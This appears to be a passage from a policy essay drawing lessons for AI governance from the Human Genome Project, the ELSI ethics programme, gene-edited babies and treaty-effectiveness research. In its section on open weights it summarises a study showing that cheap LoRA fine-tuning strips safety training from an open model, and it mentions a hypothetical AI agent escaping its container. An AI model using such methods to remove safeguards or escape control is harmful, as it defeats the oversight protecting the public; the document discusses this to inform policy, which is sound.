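The contest is also a poor example of restraint. When a rival appeared, the public laboratories sped up and accepted a rougher first product. They could fill the gaps later, and had filled most by 2003. An AI developer that skipped safety tests to keep up with a rival might not be able to make up for the omission later.

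### What Celera's restrictions did to research

Celera's restrictions affected only some genes, and only temporarily, so an economist could measure their effect. The company stopped sequencing in 2001, but the public project continued and had released every gene in Celera's draft by 2003. Until then, academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same genes would soon be available for free.

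In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) followed 27,882 genes, including 1,682 that Celera had held. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

These gaps might have existed without the restrictions, because public laboratories had started with genes they already suspected of causing disease, and Celera's genes may have been less interesting. Williams therefore compared each gene with itself before and after the restrictions on it ended. While only Celera had a gene's sequence, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on that gene a year, a drop equal to 45 per cent of the average. The gene was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a disease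 or other trait, a fall of about 22 per cent.

Another comparison used only Celera genes, of which the public project released 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier research on the genes gave no sign that the project had released the more promising ones first. Scientists were soon publishing at similar rates on both groups, but knowledge of the genes released later stayed about a year behind. Across all the comparisons, Williams estimates the loss of later research and products at roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

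The loss to science as a whole may have been smaller, because some researchers who avoided Celera's genes presumably worked on others. Williams also points out that if Celera's arrival made the public project finish sooner, the world may have gained overall. A government could have kept that benefit and avoided the restrictions by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

Patents appear to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no large average effect on later research or products. Companies tend to patent the genes they expect to be valuable, so comparing patented genes with all others would be misleading. The 2015 version of the study instead compared 4,858 genes in successful patent applications with 10,672 in unsuccessful ones. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research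 beforehand and continued to do so afterwards. The estimates ruled out a change of more than 2 per cent in scientific papers or clinical trials. They were less precise for diagnostic tests, where a fall of up to 17 per cent remained possible.

A second method relied on the fact that the patent office assigns applications more or less at random among examiners in the same field, some of whom approve many more applications than others. Genes whose applications went to a lenient examiner were more likely to be patented, but did not attract noticeably more or less research.

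Sampat and Williams suggest that access explains the difference. A patent application makes the gene's sequence public, and academics rarely check whether someone has patented what they are working on, whereas Celera's contracts controlled who could use the data. They add that companies may have ignored many patents, or that the patents may have been narrower than people feared.

This suggests that, for AI, who owns a result matters less than whether other researchers can examine it. The leading AI companies keep their models and most of their training methods secret. They are more restrictive than Celera, which let academics look up its genes. But both studies count only useful research. If a model is dangerous, the reason for keeping it secret may be to slow down people who would build on it.

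### What kind of AI project would resemble it

Coral's proposal for a publicly funded open model is the closest match, and a small version of it exists. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and code are also public. They did not need a treaty or a partner country to build it. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but people can inspect how it works and adapt it to their needs, including in languages that companies neglect.

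A joint project to build the most capable models would be much less like the genome project. Everyone could tell how much of the genome remained to be sequenced, but AI has no such endpoint, as Coral accepts. The members would have to decide when a model was capable enough to stop, and they might disagree when stopping mattered most. The work is also harder to divide. Japan could sequence chromosome 21 without waiting for France to finish chromosome 14, but the chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are in the same place. If they were, the host country would have physical control of the project.

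Many proposals use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income and share machines that none of them would build alone. CERN does have a treaty, which excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Governments accept these terms because knowledge of the Higgs boson does not give anyone a military advantage. They would be unlikely to accept them for the most powerful AI systems.

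*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes joint research without the genome project's openness. A single, highly secure institution would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would address racing directly, which the genome project never had to do, since anyone was free to compete with it and Celera did. The ban is the difficult part, and it raises the same membership and verification problems as any other treaty limit. A closer precedent is the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union would not accept.

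*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) considers a more modest project, in which leading researchers would collaborate only on safety. This fits the genome precedent better, because the work can be divided and most of the results would be useful to everyone. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse to let it study their best models. This would be a serious handicap, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

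### What an AI project could safely publish

The Bermuda Principles could apply to everything the laboratories produced because a reference sequence is hard to misuse. Geneticists publish patients' identifiable DNA less freely. Some outputs of AI research are much riskier to share than others.

| Output | Who benefits from its release | Reason to delay or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for making models safer | All developers | Some also make models more capable |
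| Results of safety tests | Customers, regulators and other researchers | They may show criminals which model to use |
| The test questions | Other testers | Developers can train models to pass |
| Incident reports | Developers of similar systems | Attackers can exploit a weakness nobody has fixed |
| Weights of the most capable models | Anyone with enough chips to run them | Nobody can take them back |

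Safety methods are the most like sequence data, but the resemblance is not perfect. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and later helped make chatbots a commercial success. A method for detecting when a model is lying would probably be worth publishing even if it had some commercial use. The case for publishing a method that mainly made training more efficient would be much weaker.

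Publishing test results can also make developers less careful. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team may take less care if it knows how far ahead a rival is. Results on how well a model resists misuse, or how reliably it follows instructions, carry less of this risk than results on how capable it is, though many tests measure some of both.

Incident reports could follow the practice in software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and everyone else after there has been time to fix it. If an AI agent escaped from its container, other developers would need to know the technical cause within days, but the public could wait a few weeks for the details. It would be a mistake to require full publication within 24 hours or to let the company extend the deadline indefinitely.

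A funder could write these terms into its grants, as the Wellcome Trust did. Even the strongest supporters of Bermuda's daily release rule sometimes fell short of it, which suggests that funders should set terms laboratories can meet and check whether they meet them.

### Whether to publish the weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Supporters of releasing them make an argument much like the one for the Bermuda Principles. Outside researchers can look inside the model, test the developer's claims and adapt it for uses the developer never considered. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Countries that can't afford to train a frontier model get one that nobody can switch off, which would address the kind of worry India had about relying on foreign suppliers for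 CFC substitutes. Supporters also fear that secret weights would leave a few companies or governments with too much power.

Opponents reply that a developer can't add safeguards to a copy it no longer controls, and that users can remove the ones already there. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained an open model from Meta on a single chip for less than $200. In their tests, the retrained model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. This was not very dangerous because the model was not capable enough, but the same method would be far more worrying with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

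*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of open models should be measured by how much they add to what people could already do using search engines, books and existing software. For many kinds of misuse, it found too little research to tell how large that extra risk was. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

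Measuring the extra risk from releasing a model's weights is sensible when the model is no more capable than those already available, because withholding it achieves little if people can already download similar weights. But the comparison can mislead when many releases follow one another, because each may add only slightly to the risk that the previous one created. It also does not show whether the first model to cross a dangerous threshold is safe to release. Since a release is permanent, a developer that is unsure has good reason to wait, and can meanwhile let selected researchers study the model on the developer's own computers.

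Waiting preserves only some of the benefits of openness. Researchers who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, and the company can choose whom to admit. Having a public body decide who gets access would reduce this problem. Williams found that Celera's terms reduced research even though academics could use its data for free, which is a reason to make access broad and easy.

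### Whether there is room for a public consortium

The public genome project had been running for eight years when a company with a budget of about $300 million began competing with it in 1998. In AI, companies are far ahead of public projects and have far more money. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. At that rate, they spend in little more than a week what the United States spent on the entire genome project, adjusted for inflation. The European Commission's planned fund for very large AI computing centres, announced in February 2025, is worth €20 billion, or about three weeks of the four companies' spending.

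A public consortium is therefore unlikely to lead the frontier unless governments spend on a wartime scale or take over what companies have built. Staying some way behind the frontier is much cheaper, as DeepSeek and the Swiss universities found, and would be enough for an open civic model. Safety research and testing are affordable too. A consortium with $1 billion a year could pay 2,000 researchers $250,000 each and have half its budget left for computing power.

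Public money can also pay for data that companies have little reason to collect. Since the 1970s, biologists have deposited the shapes of proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. No single company would have paid for decades of laboratory work and then given the results away. Similar public collections could support AI in medicine or materials science without adding much to the dangers of frontier models.

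The harder problem for a safety consortium would be getting access to frontier models. Public AI researchers depend on companies for the models they need to study, whereas in genomics it was the company, Celera, that depended on data from the public project. NIH and the Wellcome Trust could impose conditions because laboratories needed their grants. The largest AI companies do not need research grants, but they want government contracts, permits for data centres and connections to the electricity grid. Governments could make access for safety researchers a condition of any of these, although a government worried about falling behind a rival might be reluctant to do so.

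## Ethics research inside the genome project and rules on its use

The US genome budget also paid for research on the harm that genetic knowledge could do. Doctors would soon be able to tell healthy people that they carried a gene for a serious disease, often years before anyone could treat it, and insurers or employers might turn those people away. The programme that studied these problems is called ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social implications. Several writers now want an equivalent for AI.

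### How ELSI began and who controlled it

James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, announced the idea of funding ethics research within the project in 1988, at the press conference on his appointment to lead the NIH genome programme. *Adapt or perish* describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected. The *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* by NHGRI, the NIH institute that ran the project, puts ELSI's share of the NIH genome budget at 3 per cent in 1990, or $1.5 million, and about 5 per cent from 1992. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that the Department of Energy had planned nothing similar until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. The department then set aside 3 per cent for such research.

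In 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5 per cent of its genome project budget on ethics research. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets the institute's director spend less in a year with too few good proposals.

By late 1999 the two agencies had spent $76 million on ELSI, according to NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000). Most of the money went to university researchers who proposed their own projects. One early project examined what genetic testing would mean for insurers, and another studied the use of DNA evidence by the police and courts.

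A joint working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and others advised both agencies and set up task forces on policy. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins answered that the group was not a free-standing commission and had to accept some limits.

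An outside review that year found the group's task too broad for any single body. It recommended moving policy questions to a committee under the health secretary, and the group's remaining members resigned. Later advisory groups mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to get rid of an inconvenient group. They note that other government committees took over much of the group's policy work, though few were truly independent of NIH.

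### From a task force to the law of 2008

ELSI's clearest link to legislation began in 1991, when the working group created a task force on health insurance. In 1993 the task force recommended that insurers not use genetic information to deny or limit coverage, and that everyone have access to basic health care. In July 1995 the working group held a workshop on the subject with a breast cancer partnership, and the organisers then published recommendations against genetic discrimination. Members of Congress introduced several bills, and NHGRI reports that the drafters of some of them considered these recommendations. Louise Slaughter, a Democrat from New York, introduced one of the bills.

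Slaughter's bill grew into the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which President George W. Bush signed on 21 May 2008. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* records a vote of 414 to 1 in the House and a unanimous one in the Senate. The law bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers from using it in decisions on hiring, firing, pay and promotion.

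Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, describes the thirteen years it took to pass the law. The delay had more to do with politics than evidence. The Senate unanimously passed earlier versions in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders never brought them to the floor, and business groups lobbied against them. The bill advanced only after the 2006 election changed which party controlled the House.

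Dolan and colleagues, who work in the field, list GINA among ELSI's concrete results. ELSI can fairly be credited with defining the problem early and giving the drafters material to work from. NHGRI also helped less visibly, by co-sponsoring a fellowship. The fellow, a geneticist whom Galloway interviews in *GINA Turns 10*, worked on the bill in Slaughter's office. But Slaughter and the other sponsors kept the bill alive, and they could probably have found expert advice elsewhere.

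Congress also enacted much less than the task force had wanted. *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* points out that GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. The law protects people only until they develop symptoms. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 later stopped health insurers from rejecting people who were already ill.

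The working group had a quicker success that required no new law. Its members began talking to the federal employment commission in 1990, and in March 1995 the commission issued guidance that existing disability law covered genetic discrimination at work. An official with the power to act and some willingness to listen helped ELSI more than a sympathetic Congress did.

### The case against ELSI and the replies

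Some of the critics' best evidence came from Watson himself. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of ELSI that "it kept us from being attacked". Andrews reported a harsher remark, that Watson had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. That is one opponent's recollection, and Watson may have been joking, but ELSI's researchers had no power to stop or change an experiment.

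*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's criticism of ELSI. Kitcher thought that ELSI paid too much attention to the social effects of genetics and too little to steering the research itself, and that a programme housed inside the genome project could not criticise it independently. The 2000 review gives this view some support, since it advised ELSI to stay with genetics and genomics and not to study human cloning or stem cells, then two of the most disputed subjects in biology.

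Dependence on the funder is still a problem. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) says the institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. The institute's advisers thought it imperative that NHGRI tell researchers it still valued their work and had money for it. The grants themselves look safer, since NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes to continue them with only minor changes.

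ELSI's defenders reply that almost nobody had studied the social effects of a new technology in this way before, so policymakers had little to draw on. The programme has since paid for more than 600 projects. Any American scholar could apply, so the choice of subjects did not depend entirely on a few appointed commissioners. Dolan and colleagues add that such research should not be required to affect policy directly, and that agencies outside NIH should make the policy. These are good reasons to pay for the research, but the defenders concede that somebody else has to write and enforce the rules.

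### UNESCO's declaration of 1997

ELSI was an American programme. The closest thing to worldwide rules came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, whose member states unanimously adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in November 1997. The declaration calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", rejects discrimination based on genetic characteristics, and requires researchers to assess risks beforehand and obtain consent. It also opposes cloning people. On genetic changes that children would inherit, it only asks UNESCO's bioethics committee to study practices that might violate human dignity, and gives "germ-line interventions" as an example.

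The declaration is not a treaty, so it is not legally binding. Governments did not ratify it and face no inspection or penalty if they ignore it, which probably made it easier to agree on. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research for the declaration, but a UNESCO committee drafted it and government experts revised it, so ELSI research must have contributed less to it than to GINA.

The Council of Europe went further in the same year with the Oviedo Convention, which bans heritable changes to the genome and binds the roughly 30 states that have ratified it. China, the United States, Britain and Germany have not done so.

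### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus normally needs to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for very little benefit. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) notes that in several studies this kind of cut caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

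The experiment broke existing rules. In 2003 China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to manipulate the genes of embryos, though the ban carried no specific criminal penalty. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to go ahead with such an experiment before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But every check depended on He Jiankui's honesty or on a colleague's willingness to speak up. Provincial investigators reported that he had forged the ethics approval, raised the money privately and avoided supervision. Several American scientists had heard about the plan, and some objected in private, but none made it public.

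A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because no Chinese law yet made the editing itself a crime. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has punished anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024, the science ministry issued guidelines against any clinical use of heritable editing.

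Scientists elsewhere responded with statements, none of which created a legal duty. In 2019 eighteen researchers and ethicists from seven countries called on governments to voluntarily adopt a moratorium on heritable editing. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a way for people to report suspected violations, which addressed the silence of those who had known. The organisers of a 2023 summit in London called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, and in 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

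National laws do more to restrict heritable editing. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws treat it as too dangerous. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

Hunt describes two studies from 2026 in which scientists edited human embryos much more precisely than before, using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Significant obstacles remain before anyone could do this safely in embryos meant for pregnancy.

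Companies have also become interested in editing embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, which tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Another startup, Preventive, works in San Francisco. A third, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. The legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR of a fear that parents will travel to countries with looser rules.

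The norm against heritable editing has survived one serious violation, and governments strengthened it afterwards. But so far there has been little incentive to break it. While the tools were crude, a clinic that offered edited babies would have risked prison to sell something dangerous that few parents needed. Better tools and private investment will strengthen the incentive. With a norm against building certain AI systems, the incentive to break it would be strong from the start.

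### An ELSI for AI

In 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed in the journal *Science* that AI have its own version of ELSI. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) lists four elements of the plan: ethics research built into technical work, steady funding, the involvement of affected communities, and rigorous evidence. Nelson had in mind harms that have already happened, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and bad advice from therapy chatbots. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Coral also calls for public AI spending to include money for ethical and social research.

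Small programmes of this kind exist. *What's Economics Got to Do with It* discusses Dutch "ELSA labs", which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI applications. NHGRI (2026) describes a consortium that explores AI tools for predicting how genetic variants cause disease and studies the ethics of using these tools in medicine. The ELSI model is easy to apply to such projects because a public agency pays for the science and can fund ethics research from the same budget.

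Frontier AI is different because private companies pay for most of it. Making Science Public names this as one obstacle, along with the speed of development and the mathematics. A community can ask for a system that treats different groups fairly, but company engineers usually choose how to turn that request into a quantity for the training process to maximise. Most public involvement so far has concerned how people use AI systems, not how developers train them.

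It would be easy to require that a share of public AI spending go to ethics research. The US government has recently spent roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research, so 5 per cent would provide $150 million, several times ELSI's budget. But the condition would apply only to researchers who took the grants, so it would miss most of the work it was meant to cover. The same gap appeared on a smaller scale when He Jiankui used private money, since no funder was in a position to demand an ethics review.

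The four big technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025. Five per cent of that would be $20 billion, far more than ethics researchers could use well. Even 0.1 per cent would be $400 million, about 17 times what ELSI received in 2021.

Companies could set such a share aside themselves, but their record is discouraging. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received the promised amount. A company that funds its own critics can also treat them as Collins treated the working group, and it would not have to explain itself to Congress.

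A government could instead charge the largest developers a fee and let an independent agency award the grants. Similar fees already exist. American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their products since 1992, and the European Union charges the biggest online platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Congress or the EU could charge an AI fee on sales in its own market, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its offices. No UN body can tax companies, so an international programme would need several governments to collect fees separately and pool the money.

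An independent agency would answer Kitcher's objection better than ELSI did. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* similarly proposes reserving 5 per cent of the budget for research on deliberately cooling the planet for ethics research independent of the project. Industry could still gain influence over the agency when legislators renewed the fee, as drug companies do when they negotiate theirs with the regulator every five years. A permanent fee with a legal minimum for research, like the minimum Congress set for ELSI in 1993, would give industry fewer chances to gain that influence.

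## How much these cases can prove about AI

The proposal for an AI version of ELSI reasons from something that worked in the past to something that might work now, and so do most proposals that borrow from the ozone and climate treaties. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The past efforts succeeded.
2. Identifiable features, such as trade restrictions or open data, caused the success.
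3. The governance of frontier AI can have those features too.
4. Similar success is therefore feasible for AI.

Writers use this argument to reach two different conclusions. The weak one is that states can coordinate on a dangerous technology, and one genuine success is enough to support it, whatever caused that success. The strong one is that governments should copy a particular design, as when the Stimson Center offers Montreal's mix of incentives and penalties as a lesson for cyberspace. The strong conclusion depends on every step of the argument. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the first three steps, and treats them as independent, should be only 51 per cent sure of all three.

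### Joining, complying and changing the outcome

A treaty can succeed at attracting members, at getting them to comply, or at changing what happens in the world. In 2022 the International Science Council celebrated the Montreal Protocol on all three counts: every country had ratified it, 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls were no longer used, and the ozone layer was slowly recovering. The other cases have a more mixed record.

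| | Joining | Complying | Changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Universal, and nobody has left | High, apart from smuggling and the CFC-11 violation | Large, especially in poorer countries |
| Kyoto Protocol | Targets for developed countries only, without the United States | All 36 full participants met their targets | Small |
| Paris Agreement | Nearly universal, but the United States has left twice | Many plans arrive late, and missing a target is no breach | Probably some, but hard to measure |
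| Human Genome Project | Laboratories in six countries | Data often came out later than agreed | A free sequence, when a company planned to sell one |

The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest reason to doubt the first step. Its participants kept their promises, and it could count as a success if judged by membership or compliance rates, but world emissions kept rising.

Even for the Montreal Protocol, official compliance figures can mislead because they leave out smuggling. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that at some American ports, CFCs ranked second only to drugs in the total value smuggled. Industry estimated that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use had been bought illegally. The main buyers were garages that recharged old car air conditioners, since converting one to another coolant cost between $200 and $800. An American government scientist warned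 that cheating of only 10 per cent could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

DeSombre expected CFC smuggling to fade as old cars were scrapped. The level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has since fallen about a third of the way from its peak to where it was before the ozone hole appeared. So the first step holds for Montreal on the most important measure. Paris offers much better evidence that states will join an agreement than that the agreement will change what they do.

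An AI treaty would be harder to judge by its outcome. If the chance of a catastrophe without a treaty were 2 per cent a year, there would be an 82 per cent chance of ten years passing without one. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a treaty had worked. Governments would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many developers had adopted a safety practice, which reflect compliance more than outcomes.

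### Why famous successes are weak evidence

People cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked. Hundreds of other environmental agreements attract much less attention, and leaving them out makes success look more common than it is.

How a precedent was chosen affects how much it can prove. Suppose someone thinks that treaties restraining a technology succeed either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. If a treaty picked at random succeeded, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50 to 83 per cent, because a success is five times as likely under that rate. But if a colleague searches through 20 treaties and presents the best one, its success raises the probability only to 53 per cent, because even at the lower rate there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded.

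Selection also makes it difficult to identify which features caused success. If eight out of ten successful treaties had a scientific panel, and so did 72 out of 90 unsuccessful ones, the share would be 80 per cent in both groups, and panels would not explain why some treaties succeeded. Someone who studied only the successes could not discover this and might think panels were important.

Like the Montreal Protocol, the climate regime has a framework convention, a scientific panel and money for poorer countries, but these were evidently not enough to produce Montreal's results. It lacks Montreal's trade bans and its power to tighten limits by vote, and fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. With only two cases, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most. Six features that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and the three precedents cover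 at most three of them.

Researchers can partly get around this by looking at the order of events within a case. China and India joined Montreal after the parties created a fund, and inventors turned to CFC substitutes after governments signed the treaty. This evidence is more convincing than a list of features, although other things were changing at the same time. The alternative is to study many treaties, including those that failed.

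### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) took the second approach in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Steven Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The studies covered treaties with more than two parties in six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. The main statistical analysis used the 82 better-quality studies.

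Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no measurable benefit overall in the other five fields. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* singles out the Kyoto Protocol as less successful than the trade and finance treaties.

Some treaties may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, by contrast, was associated with less child labour.

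The study also compared four ways of holding states to treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

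Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps do. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, because states can hardly punish a breach of a treaty that is not yet in force. Both findings could hold if governments and companies act in anticipation of binding rules. Nine months before the Montreal Protocol took effect, DuPont could already see binding limits coming and announced that it would give up CFCs.

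### The limits of that review

Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, answered "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The evidence supports a more cautious answer. Poirier and Hoffman write in their summary that many treaties have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, which are very different situations. The review's 224 studies cannot cover much of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, even after excluding the many that involve only two countries and fell outside its scope.

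Pooling studies of child labour, pollution and war also requires a common scale. The team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 scores 1. The scale measures how clearly a study detected an effect, so a small benefit measured precisely can outscore a large one measured imprecisely.

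States also choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the treaty. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. It cites an earlier analysis by Simmons, who found weak evidence that ratifying the children's convention improved measles vaccination. Conclusions about that convention may therefore depend on whether researchers look at vaccination or child labour.

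The finding about enforcement needs particular care because so many proposals for AI could rest on it. If none of the four mechanisms had any effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level would still produce at least one false positive about 19 per cent of the time. However, the team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed enforcement among the comparisons to make, so the team did not go looking for this result after the fact.

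Governments may accept treaty penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They may also insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is strongest, which would make enforcement look less effective than it is. The review's results are consistent with enforcement helping, but they do not show how much it would help a treaty on AI.

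### Where the Montreal Protocol fits

The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty with some of the features that did well in the review. It restricts trade with non-members, and its members can suspend a country's rights. It also began with a fairly small group of states, though under a UN agency. Its success is therefore roughly what one would expect from the review, and less surprising than if the protocol had relied on reporting alone.

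The Montreal Protocol is not independent proof that enforcement works. Its members rarely used penalties, and the Multilateral Fund may have done more than the trade bans to persuade China and India to join. Because every country eventually joined, researchers also have no non-members to compare with members. Before then, non-members could buy the cheaper substitutes that the treaty had encouraged, so a comparison might have underestimated the treaty's effect.

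Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillovers*, studied countries that cut ozone-depleting substances by more than the Montreal Protocol required. These extra cuts shrank under later regional trade agreements unless the agreements included provisions on those substances. This suggests that trade terms can influence what countries do about ozone, but the evidence concerns cuts beyond the legal minimum, not the decision to join the protocol.

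The review is more discouraging for the Paris Agreement and most existing AI agreements because they rely on transparency and oversight. It found no detectable effect from either mechanism.

### How particular the ozone case was

DeSombre calls the ozone experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". It was remarkable because governments acted on a danger that was still mostly theoretical, then kept adjusting the rules as they learned. It was particular because the damage came from a specific group of manufactured chemicals with limited uses, scientists could resolve the main uncertainties fairly quickly, and governments could align the leading companies' interests with a phase-out.

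The Montreal Protocol's success was due partly to luck and partly to policy. Most rich countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals faster than the protocol required. This could mean that the limits were undemanding, but DeSombre thinks such a large change in industry would have been inconceivable without international rules.

The protocol also let each government choose how to meet its limits, and one of the most effective measures was a tax that the protocol does not mention. In 1990 the United States began taxing ozone-depleting substances according to how much damage they did. The rate for CFC-11 started at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 in 1995. By then many of these chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax, and substitutes that had once looked expensive were cheaper.

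Some analysts credit the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals more to taxes on them than to regulations. DeSombre replies that governments would probably not have introduced those taxes without the Montreal Protocol. If both are right, governments that copied the protocol's text for AI could still miss much of what made it work, because they would also need domestic measures that made the safer choice cheaper for companies.

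Frontier AI shares few of the ozone case's advantages. Advanced chips are a specific manufactured product, but the models trained on them have uses throughout the economy. Experts still disagree widely about the size of the danger, and the leading developers have no safer product to sell instead. These differences make the third step the weakest part of the case for copying Montreal.

### Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetics

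Some researchers respond by looking for precedents that resemble AI more closely. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies on the characteristics that seemed most relevant to governing them. "Dual use" here means that a technology has both civilian and military applications. The entries for genetic engineering describe it as it was in the 1970s.

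| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer addresses the problem of fit by matching different kinds of AI to different precedents. AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware might suit an international system like the one for nuclear technology. If the risks are small, loose governance by engineers and companies, like the internet's, could be enough. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, genetic engineering may be the better guide. In the 1970s biologists agreed to pause some experiments, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to settle safety rules. Researchers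 everywhere observed that pause. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of those who signed the call ignored it. Vermeer attributes this to the lack of agreement about the risks.

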